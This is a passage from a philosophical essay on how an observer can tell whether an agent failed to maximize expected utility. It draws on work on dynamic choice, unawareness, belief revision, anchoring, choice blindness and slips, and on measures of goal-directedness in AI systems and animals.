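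Worse, if we first subtract 3 from each of her original utilities, her preferences don't change, but the method now gives 0, 2.2 and 1.2, which puts the worst prize back at the bottom. If there is a fact about how Rhoda ranks these outcomes, the new utilities can't reflect it. Anyone could compute them with the formula without learning more about her.

So Baccelli and Mongin's demand is best seen as a test of explanations. A description can be trivial in their sense and still be true, since the guest may really have been polite. But developing a description makes it easier to check. A complete account of regret, for example, has consequences for many choices besides the one it was meant to excuse.

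### Known utilities, unknown information

An observer who knows the agent's utilities from another source can find failures without knowing what she believed. Gilboa and Samuelson showed this for choices made at one time. But the agent often learns as she goes, so what looks like a mistake may be a reasonable response to new information.

An example in de Oliveira and Lamba (2025), in *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, is a chief executive who can invest in a project in two rounds, each costing 1 unit. The finished project returns 4 if conditions are good and nothing if they are bad:

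| | Never invests | Invests once, then pulls back | Invests twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good conditions | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Bad conditions | 0 | −1 | −2 |

She invests once and pulls back, which is worse in either state than never investing. Her choices can still be rational. Suppose her credence in good conditions was 0.8 at first, and she expected to learn the truth before the second round. Her initial investment then had an expected utility of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) = 1.4. When she learned that conditions were bad, pulling back limited her loss to 1. A critic can't show that she chose irrationally without knowing more about her information.

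In another of their examples, a firm can bet now on one of two technologies, or wait and bet later. The right technology is worth 5 and the wrong one 3, but waiting reduces these values by 30%. The firm waits, so it can get at most 3.5. An immediate bet on either technology might have yielded only 3, but tossing a coin to choose between them immediately would have given an expected utility of 4, whichever was right. The firm therefore should not have waited, whatever it knew or expected to learn. Waiting could have been rational if it had reduced the values by 20% or less, since the firm might have thought each technology equally likely to be right and expected to find out which one was.

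Their main theorem generalizes the coin toss. Let a be the sequence of acts that the agent performed. No beliefs and information could make it optimal if and only if there is a plan D for deviating from whatever she was going to do, such that:

u(D(a), s) > u(a, s) for every state s

u(D(b), s) ≥ u(b, s) for every sequence of acts b and every state s

The plan must improve on what she did in every state, and it must never make any other sequence worse. It can depend only on what she has done or is about to do, since she may not know what she will do later. The executive can't follow the advice "don't invest if you are going to pull back", because when she invests she doesn't yet know that she will pull back. She could follow "never invest", but that would leave her 2 units worse off if conditions were good and she would otherwise have invested twice. No plan meets both conditions for her.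 The firm, however, could have followed the advice "if you are about to wait, toss a coin instead", which doesn't affect what it gets from immediate bets.

To show that a sequence is irrational, an observer would otherwise have to examine every belief the agent might have started with and everything she might have learned. By this theorem, a single plan is enough. (The theorem assumes that what the agent learns doesn't depend on what she does.)

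Observing more people can also reveal a failure. One executive who pulls back may be rational, but de Oliveira and Lamba show that if more than two-thirds of a large group pull back, not everyone in the group can be. Each executive who pulls back loses 1 and the others gain at most 2, so the group's average would be below zero, worse than if no one had invested.

All of these results depend on the utilities. Suppose 5, 3.5 and 3 are sums of money, and the firm is so cautious that it prefers a certain 3.5 to an even chance of 5 or 3. Then waiting may have been right. De Oliveira and Lamba prove that the more risk-averse an agent is, the fewer sequences an observer can rule out. So an observer could excuse the firm's waiting if he chose its attitude to risk after seeing it wait, but not if he learned that attitude from, say, its insurance contracts, even if he invented its beliefs years later.

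### Simple goals and successful predictions

Researchers who want to know whether an AI system pursues goals have a similar problem, because they can always say that its goal is to do exactly what it does. They can avoid this by preferring simple utility functions or by requiring that the attributed goal help predict behavior.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, mention a penalty for complex utility functions as one option. Such a penalty works best on long records of behavior. An observer would need a very long list to give a utility of 1 to exactly what Ana did on each of a thousand mornings, whereas "she wants to be on time" is short. But for a single morning, "taking the bus has utility 1 and anything else has 0" is about as short as a description can be. People also have complicated desires. The mother who cares about both her children's happiness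 and a fair draw has a more complex utility function than an observer who ignores fairness would give her, and the complex one is correct. An observer has reason to suspect an elaborate excuse when a simpler explanation is available, but still needs to find out what the agent wanted.

MacDermott and colleagues measure how well a goal predicts behavior. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and then moves left or right. For each level of success the mouse might have at getting the cheese, they find the most random behavior that would achieve it. They then choose the one that best predicts the mouse's actual behavior and compare its predictions with random guessing.

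Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives this a probability of 0.8, and its average logarithmic score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness with respect to cheese. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would have a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions. So would a mouse that always went away from it, because the measure reflects how predictable the behavior is given the goal. To find a failure, the observer also has to know that the mouse wants to reach the cheese rather than avoid it.

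An observer who doesn't know the goal can try many utility functions and take the one with the highest score. But if utility may depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic system gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goal-directedness with respect to chosen features of the world, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. An observer could likewise decide that Ana's utilities may depend on when she arrives but not on how she travels. This would rule out her friend's defense even if she really had wanted a quiet seat, so the observer also needs evidence for the choice of features.

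One of their experiments shows how a fitted goal can go wrong. A simulated agent took an optimal path across a grid to a goal region of one to four squares. As the region grew, the true goal's score fell, because a larger region is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. But when the researchers searched for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest part of the region, so a utility function that valued only those squares predicted its path better than the true one did.

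An observer could tell these two goals apart by blocking the nearest squares. An agent that wants to reach any part of the region would then go to another part, but an agent with the narrower goal would have no reason to. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that true goals may keep predicting behavior when circumstances change, while spurious ones may not, though they leave this for future work. Fitting the behavior from which the observer derived a goal is therefore weak evidence for that goal, and predicting new behavior is much stronger evidence.

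*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such test can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that goes toward a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it may or may not still go if it could eat the cheese only tomorrow. The paper argues that in general we can't distinguish a goal from the same goal with one more condition attached, so the test measures only how well a model fits a system.

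Looking inside the system may not settle the matter. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that goals aren't directly encoded in the weights, because networks can achieve the same goal in many ways. They acknowledge that the choice of classifiers might explain the result. They also accept that measures of goal-directedness can be practical tools if researchers make their assumptions explicit.

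Their questions about the mouse show that a few observations leave many goals possible. Experiments, such as swapping the cheese for other food, could rule out some of these. But an observer may not need to identify the exact goal. If he has good evidence that the mouse wants either this cheese, any cheese or relief from hunger, and it walks away from the only food in the maze, it has chosen badly whichever of the three it wants. Similarly, Ana may have wanted to be on time for its own sake, to make a good impression or to get the job. If each aim depended only on her arriving on time, the train was the better choice whichever she had.

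More fundamentally, Rajcic and Søgaard claim that a system may have no goal apart from the models people use to describe it. If they are right about some system, a later description of its goals can be wrong about how it behaves, but not about what it really wanted. Someone who thinks Ana's desires were mental states can reject that conclusion about her.

### Does the date matter?

Ana could avoid much of this trouble by writing down her options, outcomes and utilities before she leaves the house. Nobody could then accuse her of adjusting them to fit what she did, and her friend couldn't attribute to her a desire for a quiet seat that she had never mentioned.

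But even a description written before she acts may be unable to reveal a failure. Suppose that on Sunday night she writes, "Whatever I do tomorrow has utility 1, and everything else has utility 0." No act on Monday could conflict with these utilities. If she means the note as a rule for scoring her acts, whatever she turns out to want, then it is a stipulation. Even a sincere note may leave out something she cares about, such as the fare.

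The description doesn't have to come before the act, either. The firm's insurance contracts would be just as informative about its attitude to risk if nobody read them until after it had waited, because they recorded that attitude independently of the decision the observer is judging. A description written before the act can't have been tailored to it, so its date is good evidence of independence. Someone who writes afterward can get similar assurance by relying on facts that the act didn't produce, or by testing his description on choices he didn't use to construct it.

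Later evidence can even be better than an early record. Suppose Ana writes on Sunday that she cares only about being on time. On Monday she wakes up nervous and texts her sister from the bus stop that she needs a seat to rehearse and would rather risk being late than arrive unprepared. If her friend finds the text that evening and uses it to describe her preferences, his description is more accurate than her Sunday note because it matches what she wanted when she got on the bus.

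## Outcomes and preferences the agent did not have when she acted

Ana's text from the bus stop is good evidence because she had thought of the outcome and had a settled preference about it. Sometimes an observer can search just as hard and find nothing, because the agent had never thought of the outcome in question or had no settled preference about it.

When Columbus sailed for India, he presumably considered drowning, turning back, losing some ships and reaching India. As Karni and Vierø (2010) point out in *Reverse Bayesianism*, he could not have considered discovering a new continent. The value of that discovery therefore can't show that the voyage maximized his expected utility, because he had no credence in it. An admirer who wants to count the discovery has to make up a credence for him, and nothing in the ship's log could show that the number was wrong. Columbus may still have chosen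 well, but that depends on the outcomes he did consider.

Unawareness differs from thinking something unlikely. Someone who gives an event a credence of 0.001 can say what odds she would need to bet on it. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, suggest a way to tell the two apart. If we tell her that the event might or might not happen, we give her no information, so her decision should stay the same if she had already considered it. If she had not thought of it, the remark may change her mind. (Their definition also covers familiar things that slip someone's mind, like the taxi Ana forgot.)

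Being unaware of an outcome is also different from giving it zero credence. One reason to prefer a short contract to a long one is that the near future is easier to foresee. Someone who gave zero probability to everything she had left out of a long contract would think the omissions lost her nothing, so she would not see this advantage in the short one.

### Small worlds

Savage's idea of a small world, a description that leaves out part of what matters, gives one picture of an agent who has missed something. Dekel and colleagues illustrate it with someone who can buy an umbrella, save her money or invest it in Haiti. If we treat their figures as utilities, the full problem is:

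| | Umbrella | Save | Invest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, revolution in Haiti | 5 | 0 | −100 |
| Rain, no revolution | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| No rain, revolution in Haiti | 6 | 8 | −100 |
| No rain, no revolution | 6 | 8 | 10 |

She has thought about rain but not about a revolution, so her own table has only two rows, "rain" and "no rain". The umbrella and the savings have a definite utility in each row, but the investment does not.

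Economists have proposed several ways to evaluate options whose outcomes the agent has not fully specified. Modica, Rustichini and Tallon suggest that she tacitly assumes there will be no revolution. The investment is then worth 10 in both rows, so it is her best option however likely she thinks rain is, and she fails to maximize expected utility if she buys the umbrella. Ghirardato instead lets her see a set of possible results, here −100 and 10, and gives the worse one a weight α that reflects her pessimism. The investment is then worth 10 − 110α. If her credence in rain is 0.5, the umbrella is worth 5.5 and saving is worth 4, so the umbrella is her best option if α is above about 0.04.

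An observer who can choose between these proposals after she buys the umbrella can therefore decide as he likes whether she failed to maximize expected utility. To avoid such an arbitrary verdict, he needs to know how she saw the investment. If she asked her broker how bad things could get, she was probably not assuming a return of 10. Dekel and colleagues note that Ghirardato's theory takes her view of the investment as given and includes no method for discovering it from her preferences.

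### Why standard models of knowledge exclude unawareness

The standard economic model of knowledge lists states and specifies, for each one, which states the agent cannot rule out. She knows whatever is true in every state she cannot rule out. The model implies that whenever she does not know something, she knows that she does not know it. This fits a basketball fan who has forgotten how Vancouver did against Sacramento, but not one who has never imagined that the league might put a team in Toulouse. He does not know that it will, and he is unaware that he does not know.

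John Geanakoplos proposed a looser model, illustrated by a scientist who runs a routine experiment. If the ozone layer is disintegrating, a strange result alerts her to it. If it is not, she gets the expected result and learns nothing. In that case she does not know that the ozone layer is disintegrating, and she does not know that she does not know. But Dekel and colleagues find the example puzzling, because she is supposed never to have thought of disintegration, yet the model represents her ignorance as an inability to rule it out.

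They also report a general proof that loosening the model in this way is not enough. The proof assumes that someone who is unaware of a possibility does not know it, does not know that she does not know it, is unaware of being unaware of it, and can never know which possibility she is unaware of.

Suppose Ana is unaware that job interviews ever take place on trains. Then she is also unaware of her unawareness, so she does not know that she does not know of it. But there is no state in which she knows of her unawareness, and in the standard model an agent knows everything that is true in every state. So she does know that she does not know of it, which is a contradiction. The same contradiction would arise whatever she was unaware of, so nobody in such a model can be unaware of anything.

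Dekel and colleagues attribute the problem to using one list of states as both the analyst's description of the world and the agent's. An observer who judges Ana afterward should likewise keep his table separate from hers.

### Paying to keep options open

An agent may suspect that her table is incomplete without knowing what is missing. The economist David Kreps looked for evidence of this suspicion in an agent's desire for flexibility. Suppose the company invites Ana to a second interview next week, and she could commit now to a rule such as "take the bus if the station reports delays, and otherwise take the train". If her list of states were complete, she could write the best instruction for each state and lose nothing by committing. If she would still rather decide on the day, she must expect to learn something that she cannot yet write into the rule.

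In Kreps's theory, she values a menu as if she will discover which of several hidden states obtains and then take the best option on the menu. In the simplest case, the value of menu m is

V(m) = Σ max U(b,h)

where the sum runs over the hidden states h, and the maximum is the utility of the best option b on the menu in that state.

Her preferences among menus may not determine the hidden states. Dekel and colleagues imagine someone who cares only about how many of three options a menu contains. Perhaps there are three hidden states, and each option is worth 1 in a state of its own and 0 in the others. Menus of one, two and three options are then worth 1, 2 and 3. Or perhaps each option is worth 2 in one state, 1 in another and 0 in the third, with a different option best in each state. The menus are then worth 3, 5 and 6. Both accounts rank the menus the same way, so we cannot tell from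 her choices which is correct. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini solved this problem by letting menus contain lotteries. Her preferences among such menus determine a unique set of hidden states, with some technical qualifications.

Even then, an observer learns that she thought she might come to prefer the bus, but not what would make her prefer it. The theory also does not yield meaningful probabilities for the hidden states. Dekel and colleagues doubt that anyone can clearly separate aversion to unforeseen events from ordinary caution about unknown probabilities.

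An agent's choice may reveal a failure to maximize expected utility even when she cannot specify every outcome. Suppose a train ticket costs the same as a pass for the train or the bus, and Ana would rather have the pass in case something comes up. If she buys the train ticket anyway, she has chosen the option she values less, even if neither she nor an observer can say what might come up. Karni and Vierø (2014) go further and model people who assign a utility to discovering things they cannot yet imagine, some of which may not exist.

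### Credences after a discovery

Before her second interview, Ana expects the train to be as reliable as last time, so her credence is 0.9 that she will be on time and 0.1 that she will be late. Then another candidate tells her that the director sometimes takes that train and interviews applicants in their seats, in which case it does not matter when they arrive. Ana had never conceived of this outcome, so she now has a third possibility besides the two she had assumed covered everything.

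Ordinary Bayesian learning cannot produce this change, because it only redistributes probability among possibilities the agent already has. Karni and Vierø propose a rule they call reverse Bayesianism, on which a discovery leaves the ratios between the old probabilities unchanged. If Ana gives the new possibility a probability of 0.20, the old ones have to share the remaining 0.80:

On time: 0.80 × 0.9 = 0.72

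Late: 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.08

Being on time is still nine times as likely as being late. The name fits because ordinary learning would undo the change. If Ana found out that the director was away, she would rule out an interview on the train and return to 0.9 and 0.1. The figure of 0.20 has to come from outside the rule, such as from the other candidate's remark that such interviews happen about one day in five. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesianism doesn't specify where a person's first probabilities come from either.

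They derive the rule from assumptions about preferences. One is that the discovery does not change her preference between two acts that differ only in the old states. Another is that it does not change how she ranks lotteries over the old outcomes.

If these assumptions hold, an observer who meets Ana only after her discovery can work out her attitudes at the first interview. He divides 0.72 by 0.80 to get 0.9, and he can keep her utilities for being on time and being late unchanged.

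The observer should not use the new outcome to evaluate Ana's first choice. Suppose Ana would hate to be interviewed in front of commuters, and this has a utility of −1. The train now has an expected utility of 0.72 × 1 + 0.08 × 0 + 0.20 × (−1) = 0.52. The bus still has 0.60 if the director's habits have no bearing on it, so she should take the bus next week. But this doesn't show that she should have taken the bus to the first interview. The observer may be right that she would have hated an interview on the train then too, since she has always disliked speaking in front of strangers. But she had no credence in that outcome when she chose, so it played no part in the train's expected utility.

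### When a discovery changes the old ratios

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism is not a general requirement of rationality. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late, and he is convinced that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had not occurred to him. He now thinks an affair is less likely relative to the possibility that the two are just good friends. He seems rational, even though he has changed the ratio between the probabilities of two possibilities he was already aware of, which reverse Bayesianism forbids.

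The same can happen when a discovery divides old possibilities instead of adding to them. Someone is wondering whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy when she realizes that its language could be easy or difficult. She thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so she expects easy language, and she associates easy language with thrillers. She therefore considers a thriller more likely than she did before.

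A defender can divide such cases into two steps. First the man becomes aware of the party, which does not change the old ratios. Then he learns something else that does change them. Steele and Stefánsson see no reason to posit the second step, because nobody has told him anything further. In other cases there is a clear reason to posit it. If the other candidate adds that the director started interviewing on the train because it is so often late, Ana gets ordinary evidence as well as a new idea.

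Either way, the observer can no longer work backward from her present credences. Suppose that after this conversation Ana gives 0.40 to being on time, 0.40 to being late and 0.20 to an interview on the train. If he divides her credence in being on time by 0.80, the total for the first two outcomes, he gets 0.5, which is lower than the 0.6 she gave the bus. He would conclude that she should have taken the bus to the first interview, even though her credence that the train would be on time was 0.9 when she chose it. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalize the model so that a discovery can also rule out some of the old possibilities. Those possibilities then have probability zero, and dividing cannot recover their earlier probabilities.

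### Preferences that the act creates

Sometimes the agent knows that an outcome is possible but not what it would be like. In *Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul (2014) discusses people deciding whether to have a first child. Becoming a parent may be the only way for someone to learn what parenthood is like, and it may also change what she cares about most. Paul argues that the agent therefore cannot decide in the usual way, by imagining the outcome and judging how much she would value it.

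Suppose a woman who leaned toward not having children has a child, and a year later nothing matters more to her than the child. An observer who cites this love to show that she maximized expected utility is using a preference that her choice produced. If she had stayed childless, she might have come to treasure her independence, and the observer could have cited that instead.

Richard Pettigrew replies in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that she can take such changes into account beforehand. Other parents' experience gives her evidence about what she would come to want. She can then take a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves, and choose the option with the highest expected value.

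To keep the arithmetic simple, leave out her past selves and any uncertainty about her future ones. Her present self gives parenthood a utility of 4 and childlessness 6. If she has a child, her future self will give parenthood 9, and if she does not, her future self will give childlessness 6. With a weight of w on the future self, parenthood scores 4(1 − w) + 9w = 4 + 5w, and childlessness scores 6. Parenthood is the better choice if w is above 0.4. (The average makes sense only if the utilities of different selves are on a common scale.)

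Her later love for the child can count in favor of her choice, but only through what she expected when she chose and how much weight she gave her future wishes then. If that weight was 0.2, parenthood scored 5 and she failed by her own standard, even if she never regrets it. An observer who sets the weight at 0.5 because she seems so happy is stipulating it. He would be reconstructing it if he had found a letter from her saying that her wishes in ten years should count as much as her wishes now.

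Paul worries that someone who decides based on other people's reports is no longer living by her own values. That may be a reason not to decide in Pettigrew's way. If the woman did not decide that way, and had no other settled preference between the two lives, neither option had a higher expected utility for her, so she did not fail to maximize it whichever she chose.

### Prices without prior preferences

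Even people buying ordinary things may not have settled preferences. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each product for the last two digits of their social security number in dollars, then stated the most they would pay for it. A random procedure could make either answer binding, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

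The arbitrary number, or anchor, had a large effect. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Across the six products, the correlation between the number and the offer ranged from about 0.32 to 0.52. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. They seemed to know which product they preferred without knowing how much either was worth to them.

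Unfamiliarity with the product does not seem to explain this. In another experiment, 132 people listened to an unpleasant 30-second noise. The researchers asked some of them whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear it for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The average was 40 cents among people first asked about 10 cents and 60 cents among those first asked about 50, and the gap did not close over nine rounds. But both groups wanted more money for longer noises, and the ratios between their prices for different lengths were similar across the groups.

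Ariely and colleagues explain this pattern by supposing that a person starts with only a range of acceptable prices. An arbitrary influence can settle her first choice within the range, and she then makes later choices that fit it. Another of their experiments supports this. They gave 44 students three different noises, with anchors of 10, 50 and 90 cents for some students and the reverse order for the others. The first anchor influenced the students' prices for the last noise more than the latest anchor did. Those who had started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, and those who had started at 90 asked for 63.

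Consistent choices may not reflect preferences the agent had before her first choice. Ariely and colleagues observe that someone who remembered all her choices and accepted transitivity would never violate it, even if her first choice was arbitrary. An observer who infers her utilities from all her choices may describe her correctly from the second choice onward but be wrong about the first.

An agent can still fail to maximize expected utility when her preferences fix only a range of values. If the most a buyer would pay for a bottle of wine is somewhere between $5 and $30, neither buying it nor refusing it at $25 conflicts with her preferences. But refusing it at $3 would conflict with them, and so would paying $40.

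Later experiments suggest that anchors often have weaker effects than this. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the product experiment in a laboratory with somewhat different goods. Among 79 students who named selling prices, the correlations with the anchor ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, and only one was statistically significant. The correlations were all close to zero among 78 students who named buying prices. Anchors had no effect on the prices of simple lotteries. Fudenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their changes to the procedure might explain the difference.

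*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies and found a moderate anchoring effect overall, smaller than in the early studies. The effect tended to be larger outside the laboratory and when the anchor was not random. A price that seems informative about a product may change a buyer's beliefs about it, so those larger effects are weaker evidence that she had no preference. The experiments show that an orderly series of prices is not enough to establish that people had prior preferences, though they do not show that people generally lack them.

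### Explaining a choice one did not make

An observer could instead ask the agent for her reasons. Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested how reliable such answers are in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They showed each of 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

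The participants noticed only 13% of the switches at the time. When they missed a switch, they usually explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen was not wearing any. The researchers found no clear difference in emotion, detail or certainty between these explanations and the ones people gave for their real choices.

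The man was probably sincere about the earrings, but they cannot have been his reason for choosing a woman without them. The experimenters knew this because they had recorded his choice before the switch. He may still have slightly preferred the first face when he chose it and then forgotten why, and people might be harder to fool about choices that matter more to them.

A mistaken explanation may also become true later. When Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2014) had people choose again from the same pairs of faces, those who had been given the face they rejected became more likely to choose it. Similarly, if Ana's friend asks her in the evening why she took the bus, she might say she wanted a quiet seat, believe it, and take the bus for that reason from then on. Her sincerity and later choices would both support that explanation, but it could still be false of the morning she first took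 the bus.

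## Failure through interference nobody foresaw

Suppose an observer has good evidence of what Ana believed and wanted, and given those beliefs and desires, the train was her best option. She took it, but a tree that nobody expected to fall blocked the line, and she missed her interview. She maximized expected utility, but it still seems natural to say she failed, because she set out to arrive on time and didn't.

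On this account, an agent fails when an event outside her plan prevents her from reaching her goal. To say she failed is to judge her action, not her choice. This judgment seems to require less information than the expected utility formula, because the observer needs to know what Ana was trying to do and what stopped her, but not how likely she thought a delay was or how much she would have minded one. If so, she could fail in this way even if nobody ever specified her utilities.

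### Acts that an agent turns out to be unable to perform

An event can interfere with Ana's act or with its effects. If the elevator in her building gets stuck on her way out, she never takes the train. In the case of the tree, she takes the train, but the tree stops it from getting her there.

If Ana has thought of fallen trees, she can allow for them by giving some credence to states in which the train is late. She can't allow for the elevator this way, because the expected utility of taking the train averages only the outcomes in which she takes it. In *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, Pollock (2002) describes someone choosing between going to a movie and reading at home. He would enjoy the movie more, but he can get there only by bus, and he thinks there is a 50% chance of a bus strike. The possible strike should affect his decision, yet it makes no difference to the expected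 utility of going to the movie.

One solution is to evaluate trying to act rather than acting. Suppose someone offers you $10 to wiggle your left index finger ten minutes from now, or $100 to wiggle your right one, which is paralyzed but may recover by then. Trying to wiggle the right finger is worth $100 times your chance of success, so it is better if that chance is above 0.1.

However, Pollock argues that people can't always try. If you watch someone burn a wooden block and he then asks you to paint it red, nothing you could do would count as trying. If you wrongly believed that the block had survived, you might be able to try. Some time always passes between a decision and the act, so nobody can be certain when she decides that she will still be able to try. Evaluating decisions doesn't work either. Pollock imagines that his decision to run for Congress would anger his wife, but that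 she would be excited once he was running. Her anger would be a consequence of the decision, but it would not be a reason against running.

Schwarz avoided these problems by restricting decision theory to agents with full control over their decisions. Pollock instead keeps ordinary acts and changes the formula:

value(A) = P(can try A) · [EU(try A) − EU(nil | can try A)]

Here "nil" means doing none of the available acts, and the last term is the expected utility of doing none of them when one could have tried A. For example, suppose you will receive $10 whatever you do. Act A would add $10, but you have only a 50% chance of being able to try it. Act B would add $1, and you can certainly do it. If you multiplied each total by the chance of being able to try the act, A would score 0.5 × 20 = 10 and B would score 11, so B would wrongly rank above A. By Pollock's formula, A scores 0.5 × (20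 − 10) = 5 and B scores 11 − 10 = 1.

The condition in the last term excludes pointless acts. Someone with a one-in-a-million chance of winning a $20 bill might consider twirling it. He can try this only if he has won, so trying has an expected utility of 20. But he would have the $20 anyway, so the formula gives twirling a value of 0. Pollock proves that his formula ranks acts in the same order as the expected utilities of policies of the form "try to do A if you can, and otherwise do nothing".

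Suppose Ana had heard rumors of a train strike, so that her credence in being able to board a train was only 0.6. If she would be late without one, trying to take the train has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and she should take the bus, which has 0.6. But events that played no part in her credences, such as those involving the elevator and the tree, don't change her expected utilities, so they can't show that she chose badly.

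### Slips

Sometimes an agent's action goes wrong even though nothing interferes with it. In an example from Amaya's *Agency and Mistakes*, someone plans to have a milkshake for lunch. At noon he leaves the office still thinking about the paper he is writing, and out of habit he goes to the salad bar where he usually eats. He hasn't changed his mind about the milkshake, and the burger place is open. Ana might likewise be so absorbed in rehearsing her answers that she walks to the bus stop she uses on other days.

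Amaya calls these performance mistakes. The person's beliefs, desires and plans are fine, but he fails to translate them into action. Amaya distinguishes the standards that behavior must meet to be an action from those it must meet to be a successful one. At a minimum, a successful action does what the agent intended. Walking to the salad bar is an action, but not a successful one. By contrast, someone who says "it was an accident" denies that what went wrong was an exercise of his agency. Ana can say this about the tree, but not about walking to the wrong stop.

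Some philosophers think that people exercise an ability only when they succeed. Heering (2024), in *Failure and Success in Agency*, argues that this makes mistakes impossible to understand. Someone who misremembers a line of a poem is exercising her ability to recite it, though badly. Likewise, if Ana walks to the bus stop by mistake, she is exercising her ability to carry out a plan, though badly. On the morning of the tree she exercised that ability well. *The irrational failure to act* argues that rationality requires us to exercise our fallible abilities, not to succeed. By that standard, the tree is no reason to call Ana irrational.

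Whether a slip is also a failure to maximize expected utility depends on what her options were. If they were the acts of taking the train and taking the bus, she took the bus, which had the lower expected utility. If they were decisions, she decided on the train and never decided on the bus, so her mistake came after the choice the formula evaluates.

An observer could deny the slip by saying that the man had a sudden desire for salad. Amaya finds explanations like this ad hoc. The desire would explain only that one lunch, while his habit also explains why the lunch was the same as on most other days, and habits tend to take over when people are thinking about something else. If he was annoyed when he remembered the milkshake, that would be further evidence against the sudden desire.

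### How can a system have a goal it never reaches?

To say that the tree prevented Ana from reaching her goal, an observer has to know what her goal was. He could ask her, but he can't ask a cat or a missile. Beginning in the 1940s, several scientists and philosophers tried to define goals by behavior alone. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) explains that they considered a system directed at an outcome if its behavior was plastic and persistent. Behavior is plastic if the system reaches the outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if, within a certain range of disturbances, the system makes changes that keep it on course. A disturbance is anything that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated for it. A falcon, for example, can reach its prey from anywhere in a field, and it changes direction when the prey moves.

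These definitions work best when the system succeeds. An observer who has watched many falcons catch prey can say what the next one is after. But a badly adjusted machine may overshoot its target every time and never recover. It is unclear how such a machine differs from one that has no target, which Tugby calls the problem of failure. The philosopher Israel Scheffler gave the example of a cat crouching at a mousehole from which no mouse emerges. Its crouching is consistent with trying to catch either a mouse or a bird.

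The most obvious solution is to consider what would have happened in other circumstances. The cat is after a mouse if it would have chased and caught one that came out of the hole. More generally, a system is directed at outcome G if it would have reached G under every intervention in some specified range. Ana was directed at arriving on time if she would have done so even with her usual entrance to the station closed or the train leaving from a different platform.

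Tugby shows that this account faces the same objections as attempts to define dispositions, such as fragility, by what would happen in other circumstances. Suppose the cat is hunting a mouse, but its owner would offer it salmon as soon as a mouse appeared. The cat is hunting now, even though it would then lose interest in the mouse and not catch it. Similarly, someone may be on his way to unlock a door even though he would give up if he saw how intimidating the lock was.

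David Lewis suggested a repair for accounts of dispositions that might also work for goals, which is to consider only cases in which the system keeps the internal properties responsible for its behavior. For the cat, these would include its interest in mice, so the case with the salmon no longer counts. But this doesn't help when the obstacle is outside the system. Suppose strange shadows disorient a bird of prey, so that it always wounds its prey and never kills it. The bird would fail even though it is trying to kill and its internal properties wouldn't change during the attack.

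The account can also attribute goals that the system doesn't have. A cat crouching at a mousehole would pursue a bowl of cream if one appeared, but it isn't crouching there to get cream.

A defender who says that a system is directed at whatever outcome it would have reached without obstacles has to explain what an obstacle is. He can't list them all, because there may be indefinitely many. If an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, his claim becomes "the outcome would have happened unless something prevented it", which is true of every outcome. By this test, Ana was directed at Paris that morning even though her train didn't go there and she didn't want to, because both facts count as obstacles.

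Some philosophers require only that a disposition show itself in a suitable proportion of cases. That would allow for occasional interference, such as a shadow or a fallen tree, but someone still has to decide how to count the cases and what proportion is suitable.

Others think a disposition is a real property, or "power", that explains what would happen in other circumstances and is not defined by it. A power is directed at a result whether or not the result ever occurs, so Tugby thinks this view has no special difficulty with failure, though he is less sure that it can explain impossible goals. Austin, Oderberg and Hill (2025), in *On the Nature of Mistakes in Nature*, doubt that powers can explain the mistakes organisms make, and propose an account based on causal feedback and the organism's flourishing. Even if the cat has a power directed at catching mice, an observer still has to discover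 this from evidence such as its behavior. He could be wrong about the cat's goal, which is an advantage over defining the goal as whatever he likes, but the theory doesn't explain how to find out what it is.

### Robustness and the consequences of failure

Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as a closed physical system that contains both the optimizer and what it optimizes. The system tends to evolve from a broad range of starting configurations toward a small set of target configurations, despite perturbations. On the morning of Ana's interview, the system would include Ana, the railroad and the office. Because the definition requires only a tendency, the system can miss its target on one morning and still be an optimizing system.

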